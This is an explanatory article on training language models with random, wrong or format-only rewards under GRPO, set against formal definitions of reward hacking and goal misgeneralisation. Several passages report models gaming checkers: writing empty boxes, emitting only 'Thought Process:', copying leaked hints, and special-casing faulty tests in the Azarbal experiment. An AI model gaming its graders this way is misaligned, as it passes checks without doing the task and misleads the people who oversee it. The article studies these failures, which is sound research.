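# Spurious rewards: when a training signal unrelated to the task still improves a model

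## How a language model is trained on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, most often mathematics. The model attempts each question several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm then makes the attempts marked right more likely in future. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these marks with random ones, and one model's mathematics scores still rose.

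### Before any reward

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token and samples one at random according to those probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the parameters that determine these probabilities so that it predicts each next token a little better. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may well produce a second exam question, but if its training text included many worked exercises, it will often produce a worked solution.

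Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The model still learns to predict the next token, and only the text changes. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo 2 this way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage on a broad corpus of mostly web data, about 3.9 trillion tokens for the version with 7 billion parameters, and a second stage on a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data.

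Training a model on text about a subject can greatly improve its performance in that subject. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm described below, reports an experiment on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After training on 400 billion tokens of general text, the model solved 2.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. After training on another 150 billion tokens of mathematics, with no reward, it solved 19.1%.

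Predicting text teaches a model to imitate. So does the usual next step, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce worked solutions to a set of questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own solutions, and training strengthens the ones that succeed. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the main difference is that fine-tuning holds the model to one worked solution per question, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets it try several.

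Reinforcement learning comes last because it can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. Developers often have to fine-tune a base model first so that its output takes the form of proper reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). The DeepSeekMath team fine-tuned on 776,000 examples, then ran reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on GSM8K went from 82.9% to 88.2%. Many of the experiments with random rewards start from a base model without fine-tuning it first.

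### One training step

For example, a question might ask for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The training set contains the final answer, 3√13, but not the steps for reaching it.

The model first samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. Each token is drawn at random, so the rollouts differ. For example, one applies the distance formula correctly, while another drops a minus sign halfway through. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per question, and the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64.

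A checker then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a fixed rule sets the reward to 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Because a rule computes the reward, RLVR needs no second network to judge responses, whereas the original DeepSeekMath experiments used a learned judge.

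The checker compares only final answers, so it cannot distinguish a correct derivation from a lucky guess. How much this matters depends on the questions. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that a model could get at least 2.69% of the training questions right in MATH, a large and popular collection of competition problems, without any reasoning, by answering "2" every time.

Next, the algorithm has to turn rewards into changes. Most of the work on spurious rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, which compares each rollout with the others in its group. Its older relative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

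Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the rollout's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group.

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the second and third. All tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so if the final answer is correct, the update reinforces pointless or mistaken steps as strongly as good ones.

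Other groups of four give other numbers:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success gets a stronger push than one success among several, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

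When all the rewards in a group are equal, whether the rollouts were all right or all wrong, every deviation from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. The formula then gives 0/0, and the convention is to set the advantage to zero. Since the advantage multiplies everything in the update, the group produces no update.

A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of getting 16 rollouts in a row wrong. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 85%. Hard questions therefore contribute almost nothing to training until the model has some ability to solve them, which has to come from pretraining and mid-training.

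### Clipping

Sampling rollouts is slow, so trainers usually squeeze several updates out of each batch. Shao and colleagues sample 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions, which makes 1,024, and update the model after every 128 of them. That is eight updates per batch. From the second update on, the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts, and GRPO keeps track of the gap with a ratio for each token:

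ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

Here π_old is the probability that the token had when the model sampled it, and π_new is its probability now. The objective that GRPO maximises is the average, over all rollouts and tokens, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The clip ratio, ε, is usually 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2.

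Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a fixed ratio. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when the model sampled it. If its rollout has a positive advantage, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.60, where the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the objective is flat, so the token gets no further push. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.40.

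The minimum in the formula ensures that clipping blocks an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. Suppose the rollout has a positive advantage, but updates on other rollouts have lowered the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.35. The ratio is now 0.7, and the minimum selects the unclipped term, 0.7 · A, over the clipped one, 0.8 · A. The gradient is therefore not zero, and the update can raise the probability again.

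The limits are not strict, because a single update can raise a token's probability past 0.60 before the clip takes effect. On the first update after sampling, the old and new models are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the clip does nothing. If a trainer makes only one update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath, clipping never takes effect, so experimenters can easily switch it off this way.

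The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Shao and colleagues set that penalty to zero, partly because it would have made their analysis less clear, so clipping is the only part of the objective in their runs that keeps the model close to its previous state.

### Two measures besides accuracy

Policy entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces rollout y for question x. A model that splits evenly between two responses has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives the first response 99% of the time and the second 1% has an entropy of 0.06.

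Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues treat the untrained model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it could already do. If the trained model's pass@1 stays below that ceiling, training may only have made it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

### The benchmarks and their age

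Most of the evidence comes from a few math tests. MATH-500 is a standard selection of 500 problems from the 2021 MATH collection. The AMC set has 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder and has 30 problems a year. Researchers report results for the 2024 and 2025 exams separately.

These test sets are small, so a single problem accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the score on MATH-500, 1.2 on AMC and 3.3 on AIME. Shao and colleagues average eight attempts per problem on AMC and AIME, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. A difference of two or three points on AIME, which has only 30 problems, is therefore weak evidence.

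The age of a benchmark matters even more than its size. Wu and colleagues point out that web-scale training text includes GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions, and developers find it very hard to filter them all out. If the problems were online before the developers gathered the text, the model may have trained on them. Its score can then rise because it calculates better or because it recalls better, and the score alone does not show which. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty checkers, concludes that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

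AIME 2025 is the natural control for memorisation among the published tests, because its questions postdate the training data of every model that Shao and colleagues examined. The alternative is to generate new questions. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operators, and Mao and colleagues used synthetic arithmetic in the style of GSM8K. No model can have memorised the answers to these questions, but they test a much narrower skill than competition problems do, so a method that fails on long arithmetic might still help with geometry.

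### The models

The central experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and OLMo 2 7B. All are far less capable than today's best models. Researchers chose them because anyone can download the weights, train them further and read the probability of every token along the way. They also need little enough computing time that researchers can train them many times. One run took Shao and colleagues about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

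OLMo is also useful because its developers publish the training data and a series of intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can try to trace a habit of the model back to the text that produced it, or watch the habit appear during training. Outsiders have Qwen's weights but not its training data, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour what it was trained on. A good part of the disagreement over spurious rewards comes from not being able to see that data. A much larger model, after far more reinforcement learning than these had, may not respond to a bad reward in the same way.

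### What the reward was supposed to do

With a working checker, correct rollouts get positive advantages because they are correct, the updates make them more likely, and accuracy goes up. The stored answers affect the model only through the rewards. If the rewards no longer depend on the answers, wrong rollouts should get positive advantages as often as correct ones do.

According to Shao and colleagues, the conventional wisdom was that RLVR needs high-quality supervision to work. Chen and colleagues describe a stronger classical view, that replacing the true reward with random noise should do harm because it encourages poor actions. Researchers could disagree about how accurate a checker had to be, but they expected training to make a model's answers more correct only if the reward carried some information about correctness.

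## Random, wrong and misspecified rewards, and how they differ from reward hacking

Reward misspecification is any mismatch, large or small, between the reward in training and what the designers want. Almost every training reward is misspecified to some degree. For example, a checker that compares strings will mark 0.5 wrong when the stored answer is 1/2. A checker that always grades final answers correctly is still misspecified if the designers want sound reasoning, because it gives full marks to lucky guesses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach those goals. One example is rewarding a model for putting its final answer in a box, which designers want only because it helps a program find the answer.

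By this definition, a reward assigned by coin toss and one from a slightly too strict answer checker are both misspecified. Improvement in mathematics is surprising only with the coin toss, because that reward is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

### Informativeness

Informativeness, J, is the chance that a correct answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong answer does:

J = P(rewarded | correct) − P(rewarded | wrong)

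Youden's index, J, is the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. *Checking the Checkers* gives the equivalent form, 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

J also sets the strength of the training signal. In a GRPO group where half the rollouts are correct, this checker gives correct rollouts an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the group's mean is about 0.45. Correct rollouts average 0.35 above that mean and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect checker both distances would be 0.5, so this checker's J of 0.7 reduces the signal to 0.7 times its full strength. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the signal's size again but not its direction. On average, correct answers earn more than wrong ones when J is positive, less when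 J is negative, and the same when J is zero.

A perfect checker rewards every correct answer and no wrong one, so its J is 1.

Majority vote needs no answer key because the trainer rewards the rollouts that agree with the model's most common answer to a question. Suppose the model produces ten rollouts for each of 100 questions. On 50 questions, nine rollouts are correct. On the other 50, one is correct and six share the same wrong answer. The vote rewards 450 of the 500 correct rollouts and 300 of the 500 wrong ones, so J is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 overall. But GRPO compares rollouts only within a question. On the first 50 questions, the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key (J = 1), while on the other 50 it pushes the model away from the correct answer (J = −0.67). If a model is usually wrong in a consistent way, the overall J can be negative.

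A format check gives a reward of 1 to any rollout with a boxed answer. Suppose seven of ten rollouts contain a box, and five of those seven are correct. The grader counts the other three as wrong because it cannot find an answer in them. The format check rewards all five correct rollouts and two of the five wrong ones, so J, the difference between those two rates, is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. After some training, the model puts a box in every rollout, so correct and wrong answers earn the reward equally often and J is 0. The updates then stop because every reward in a group is equal.

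With a coin toss, both probabilities are 0.5 and J is 0. A biased coin gives the same result.

For the last reward, the trainer picks an answer known to be wrong and rewards only the rollouts that match it, so correct answers are never rewarded. If a quarter of the wrong rollouts match, J is −0.25.

| Reward | P(rewarded, given correct) | P(rewarded, given wrong) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
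| Majority vote (example above) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Format check, some answers unboxed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Format check, every answer boxed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Known wrong label | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Shao and colleagues describe spurious rewards as having little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer. This correlation always has the same sign as J, because it equals J · √(p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)), where p is the share of rollouts that are correct and q is the share that earn the reward. The definition sets no threshold for "little", so the edge of the category is vague, and the format check moves into the category during training. Chen and colleagues use "spurious reward" more broadly, for any reward out of line with the true one, which is close to what misspecification means here. They define a random reward strictly, as a fair coin toss independent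 of both the question and the response.

J measures only how closely a reward is linked to correctness. A reward for answers that end in an even digit has a J of roughly zero, as does a reward assigned by coin toss, but a model can still learn to end its answers in an even digit.

### What it takes to hack a reward

Reward hacking is learning to score higher on the reward in a way that does worse on the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal property of a pair of rewards. Let π be a policy, which for a language model means the full set of probabilities it assigns to its next tokens, and let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the average amounts that the policy earns under two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

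V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the robot's reward but lower on the true reward. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

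That protection disappears when policies involve chance. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time, averages 1.5 clean rooms but receives an average reward of only 0.5. If it always cleans just the attic, it gets 1 room clean and receives a reward of 1. Switching from the first routine to the second raises the robot's reward but leaves the house dirtier. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that choose with some randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives every policy the same value.

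Language models choose with randomness, so the theorem is demanding for them. Suppose a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A policy's average reward is then

V(π) = P(rewarded | wrong) + J · accuracy(π)

When J is positive, this reward ranks policies exactly as accuracy does, so no policy can hack it, however noisy the reward is. With a coin toss, J is zero and the formula reduces to V(π) = 0.5. A model that solves every problem gets an average reward of 0.5, and so does one that writes gibberish. Because no change of policy raises the expected reward, the first half of the definition is never met, and the coin toss is unhackable against any true reward.

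Skalse and colleagues call a reward of this sort trivial and pass over it as relatively uninteresting, which is fair for their purpose because nobody would choose such a reward. It matters here because the model's behaviour changes even though the reward contains nothing to exploit. Chen and colleagues show that each rollout's expected advantage under random rewards is zero, but the advantages in any particular group almost never are. They are all zero only if every rollout gets the same reward, and the chance that 16 coin tosses all land the same way is about 1 in 33,000. Nearly every group therefore produces an update that doesn't depend on whether the answers were right. This includes groups for questions the model always gets wrong, which would produce no update with a working checker.

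A model can still get worse when its reward can't be hacked. An unhackable reward rules out the case where the reward rises while task performance falls, but random updates can also lower performance while the reward stays flat.

The argument holds only if the trainer tosses the coin again for each rollout. If the trainer tossed it once for every possible answer and kept the results in a table, the rewards would look just as random, but a model could learn which answers earn 1. The even-digit reward is also fixed for each answer, so a model could answer "2" to everything and earn a reward of 1 every time while getting nearly every question wrong.

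Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict, since it counts reversals that no training run would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition based on a starting policy. The training reward must first correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average traffic speed does with short commutes under ordinary human driving. It is then hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version and calls it less strict. A coin-toss reward fails the first condition because it correlates with nothing. A reward for a known wrong label is hackable under Skalse's definition, but *Correlated Proxies* would not count it as a proxy for correctness.

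### Spurious rewards that a model can hack

A format check is easy to hack if it accepts an empty box. The model in the earlier example boxes seven answers in ten and gets five right. If it learns to write an empty box and stop, its average reward rises from 0.7 to 1 while its accuracy falls from 50% to zero. Requiring something inside the box barely helps, because any number would pass the check.

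The same model could instead keep solving the problems and start boxing the three answers it used to leave unboxed. The format check would also give it a reward of 1, and if those three answers were right, its measured accuracy would rise from 50% to 80%. Which of the two policies the model learns depends on what it already writes and on what the updates happen to strengthen first.

So a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Pan and others, cited by Skalse and colleagues, found that training on deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trains language models on a flawed reward and uses the true reward only to measure the result. Of eight instruction-tuned models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the flaw. The experimenters also tried fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement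 learning. Only 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, showed the hack, but they greatly increased later hacking. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked. Like the random-reward results, these depend heavily on the model.

*Checking the Checkers* collects several cases in which models did find and exploit a flaw in the checker. One group of researchers used a language model as a judge that tended to approve any response that opened like a piece of reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. In both cases, the judge's errors depended on something the model could write, so the model could learn to trigger them, which it can't do when a checker errs at random.

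### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is meeting the letter of an objective but not its purpose, whether or not the objective is a training reward. The standard example is a boat in a racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the score also counted power-ups, and the boat learned to spin in circles collecting them. This is also reward hacking, because the score was the training reward. Universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective are gaming a specification too, but no training reward is involved.

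*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on math problems whose prompts leaked the answer as a hint. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was removed or replaced with a wrong one. The paper defines a hacking response as one that earns the reward only while the loophole exists.

That test helps tell random rewards apart from hacking. It exposes a hack by removing the loophole, and a reward decided by coin toss has no loophole to remove. After random-reward training, researchers mark the model's answers with an ordinary checker, so a higher score cannot come from exploiting the random reward. The score may still rise for uninteresting reasons, such as recall of memorised answers.

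| Case | Does the measured reward rise? | Does the intended performance rise? | Does the model exploit the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working checker | Yes | Usually | No |
| Coin toss | No, it stays near 0.5 | In some models | No, it cannot |
| Format check, model boxes its real answers | Yes | Yes, if missing boxes cost it marks | No |
| Format check, model writes empty boxes | Yes | No, it falls to zero | Yes |
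| Known wrong label, model learns to give it | Yes | No, it falls | Yes |
| Leaked hint, model copies it | Yes | No, the model fails without the hint | Yes |

The sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while true performance stalls or drops. Skalse and colleagues note that the two can rise together for a while before true performance suddenly collapses. In a run with coin-toss rewards, by contrast, the reward curve is flat from the start, and any improvement shows up only on a separate test.

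The known wrong label is the odd case in this table. A model that exploited it would get worse at mathematics, but Shao and colleagues report improvement even under rewards that correlate negatively with the correct answer, so the improvement in those runs was not reward hacking.

### Correct rewards that teach something unwanted

A spurious reward can improve a model more than the reward itself would lead us to expect. Conversely, a model can learn a behaviour that its trainers tried to exclude even when every reward is correct.

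Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, set out to produce such a case. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with test cases, one of which was incorrect. The only way to pass every test was to write special code for the faulty one, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

1. They sampled solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked 28% of the time.
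2. They threw away the hacks. They drew ten samples per problem, selected honest ones, filtered again with a language model as judge, and checked the results by hand, which caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the system prompt removed.

The trained model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the prompt left in place reduced hacking, as one would expect.

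The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the code. It mentioned the test cases in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. The filter checked only the final code, but training strengthened every token, as GRPO does with a rewarded rollout.

The effect also appeared in other models, so it cannot depend entirely on quirks of GPT-4o-mini's writing. Training on the same data raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the prompt left in.

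This evidence is limited because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set, with no numerical rewards, and the effect appeared in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say that the procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The original experiment didn't include training on the code without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation most directly; Azarbal agreed with readers that this was worth doing. One reader objected that filtering creates a mismatch between training and testing, because the model sees no hacks in training but can still produce them afterwards. That seems correct, but it doesn't explain why removing a prompt should turn a fall in hacking into a rise.

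*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that samples responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompts had permitted it. Models trained this way were less likely to learn to special-case tests or overwrite evaluation functions, even though the flawed training signal was unchanged.

Goal misgeneralisation is an older and more general version of the same problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define it as a model receiving correct feedback in training and then competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end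 of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, so the rewards could not have taught the agent which goal was intended. Placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made the mistake less likely.

Shah and colleagues add that the model must still be capable of the intended task, so an agent that gets stuck when its view is upside down does not qualify. They also found the problem without any reinforcement learning, in the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. They showed it ten dialogues in which the model asked the user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

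*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that misspecification and goal misgeneralisation can occur together, since a model can generalise badly from a reward that is already wrong. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues is not clearly a case of either, because the labels were right and, unlike in CoinRun, the test problems came from the same source as the training problems.

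### Turner's argument about what reward does

Turner, a co-author of that experiment, had expected something of the kind for years. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a reward is only an instruction to the training algorithm to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that people mistake it for a goal that the trained system will try to maximise.

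Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations were active in the robot's network at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and grasping it. At that stage, the network contains nothing about the button. Later the robot may work out that it could trigger an update by pressing the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek updates, so it has no particular reason to do so.

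Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who want that above all. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce systems whose main goal is reward, and separately that a reward should not be read as a statement of how good an outcome is.

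The pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. This is plausible for systems that learn to predict reward and then plan to obtain it. Turner's essay, however, covers only methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without such planning. GRPO is also one of these methods.

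A more serious difficulty is that language models have read about rewards, graders and training before reinforcement learning begins. The robot had no thoughts about the button, so it could not be rewarded for them. A language model can reason about what a grader will accept, and if rollouts with such reasoning score higher, training will strengthen it. Turner admits in his essay that he had not worked out what pretraining changes. The coding experiment suggests that this gap matters, because a few hundred words about passing tests were apparently enough to shift a model's behaviour.

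Ordinary reward hacking is limited evidence in this dispute. A model that copies leaked hints is doing what earned rewards in the past, and the copying looks the same whether or not the model has any aim that involves the reward itself.

The random-reward results support half of Turner's argument. A reward set by coin toss does not describe any goal, so if training with it changes a model in a consistent direction, that direction must come from the model and the update rule. This is hard to explain if a reward is purely a description of the desired behaviour.

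Experiments with random rewards provide almost no evidence about whether trained models end up pursuing reward. When a coin toss sets the reward, every policy earns the same on average, so every policy already maximises expected reward. A model that pursued only reward would have no reason to prefer one answer to another, and its behaviour could drift in the same way as that of a model without that aim.

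Rewarding a known wrong label is a slightly better test, because the policy that maximises that reward always gives the wrong answer. A model that becomes more accurate under this reward is moving away from that policy. But these training runs are short, so failing to reach the maximum is weak evidence about what much longer training would produce.

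## The experiments with random, wrong and format-only rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics questions with stored answers. They changed the reward rule between runs and kept the learning rate, batch sizes and length of 300 steps the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. Training with rewards from an ordinary answer checker raised that by 29.1 percentage points, and training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

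### How they built each reward

The ground-truth reward is the usual check against the stored answers. For the majority-vote reward, the untrained model answered every training question 64 times, and its most common answer became the label. These labels stayed fixed throughout the run, even as the model improved.

The format reward gave 1 to any rollout with at least one non-empty box. Qwen2.5-Math's standard system prompt, which precedes every question, already includes an instruction to box the final answer, so the format reward encourages the model to follow that instruction. The random reward gave each rollout 1 with a fixed probability γ, which was 0.5 in the main runs.

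The experiment with incorrect rewards used only questions where the majority-vote label was wrong when compared with the stored answer. During training, a rollout received a reward of 1 if it matched that wrong label.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but 30 of the 64 samples give 10 and only 20 give 12. The question stays in the training set with 10 as its label. During training, the model produces 16 rollouts. Seven answer 10, five answer 12, and four give another answer or none. The seven that answer 10 each get an advantage of +1.13, and the other nine each get −0.88, whether they are right, wrong or unreadable.

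The simplest way to reward wrong answers would be to flip the checker's verdict, so that everything wrong earns 1. Wu and colleagues list this separately as the inverted reward. In the same group of 16, it would give +0.67 to all eleven wrong rollouts, including any that broke off without an answer, and −1.48 to the five correct ones. Shao and colleagues' reward is much less perverse, because it favours finished solutions with an answer the model is fairly likely to give, and it penalises correct answers no more heavily than nonsense.

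Shao and colleagues hypothesise in their slides that this reward works partly as a format reward, and that reasonable chains of steps often lead to the wrong labels. They also suggest that a few labels are variants of the correct answer that the software failed to recognise, which would make some of the "incorrect" rewards correct. The incorrect run differs from the ground-truth run in its questions as well as its reward, because the selection removes most of the questions the model finds easy. This complicates the comparison between the two runs.

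### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The gains below are from the end of training. The accuracies halfway through come from a separate analysis in the same paper.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Final accuracy | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +29.1 | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Incorrect | +24.1 | 73.5% | 73.6% |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | 65.0% |
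| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% | 71.4% |

A gain of 21.4 points means 107 more problems solved out of 500. The standard error of a score near 50% on a test this size is about 2.2 points, so the gain is too large to come from a lucky choice of problems. Shao and colleagues also repeated the random-reward run with different random seeds and found consistent gains. The two-point difference between the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards, however, could easily be noise.

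The order of the last two rows depends on when training stops. Halfway through, the format-reward run was more than six points ahead of the random-reward run, but it then lost about eight points while the random-reward run kept improving. The random reward was the slowest to take effect, whereas most of the other runs improved substantially within 50 steps. It was even slower in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC.

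The text of the June 2025 version gives the 7B model's AMC gains as 13.8 points for the format reward, 24.1 for the incorrect reward and 21.4 for the random reward. These figures are identical to the model's MATH-500 gains, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The plotted AMC curves do rise under every reward.

The gain from the format reward is the easiest to explain. The grader could extract a final answer from only 78.9% of the untrained model's responses. If the model had boxed an answer every time, and the newly boxed answers had been right as often as the others, it would have scored 62.6%. That is a gain of 13.2 points, very close to its final gain of 13.8. But the model reached 71.4% at step 150, which is more than boxing alone would explain, so the reward also improved something else, at least for a while.

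### What the starting score means

The 49.4% start depends heavily on the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Responses with a readable answer | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 78.9% | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 72.1% | 55.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from earlier research | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| Sober, from earlier research | 93.1% | 61.6% |
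| Latin placeholder text | 84.1% | 68.8% |

The placeholder was the "Lorem ipsum" passage that typesetters use to fill a page, which contains nothing about mathematics or boxes. The Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that this text alone adds 19.4 points, only two points less than the model gained from 300 steps of random rewards. Other passages picked at random did not always help. Readability does not explain the differences, because the prompt with the most readable answers came third in accuracy.

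Training narrowed the gap between prompts, with runs that used the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts all reaching similar accuracy under the same training setup. If a run started at 63.2% and ended at the same 70.8%, it would gain 7.6 points, about a third of the published 21.4. The random-reward effect may survive a change of prompt, as the group reports, but its size partly reflects how poorly the default prompt suits this model. The 21.4-point gain is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the model learned from noise.

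### Changing the odds of the coin

Shao and colleagues also tested random rewards with γ set to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With every nonzero γ, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated at first, then rose by about 15 to 20 points. The time this took differed between settings.

When the probability of reward was set to zero, every rollout got the same reward, so there were no updates and the model did not change. This control shows that the gains in the other runs came from the updates rather than from a quirk of the testing procedure.

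The 0.001 setting is much stranger. The chance that a group of 16 gets unequal rewards, and so produces an update, is

1 − (1 − γ)¹⁶ − γ¹⁶

| γ | Groups that produce an update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.7% | Large gain |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | Large gain |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | Large gain |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | Large gain |
| 0 | 0% | No change |

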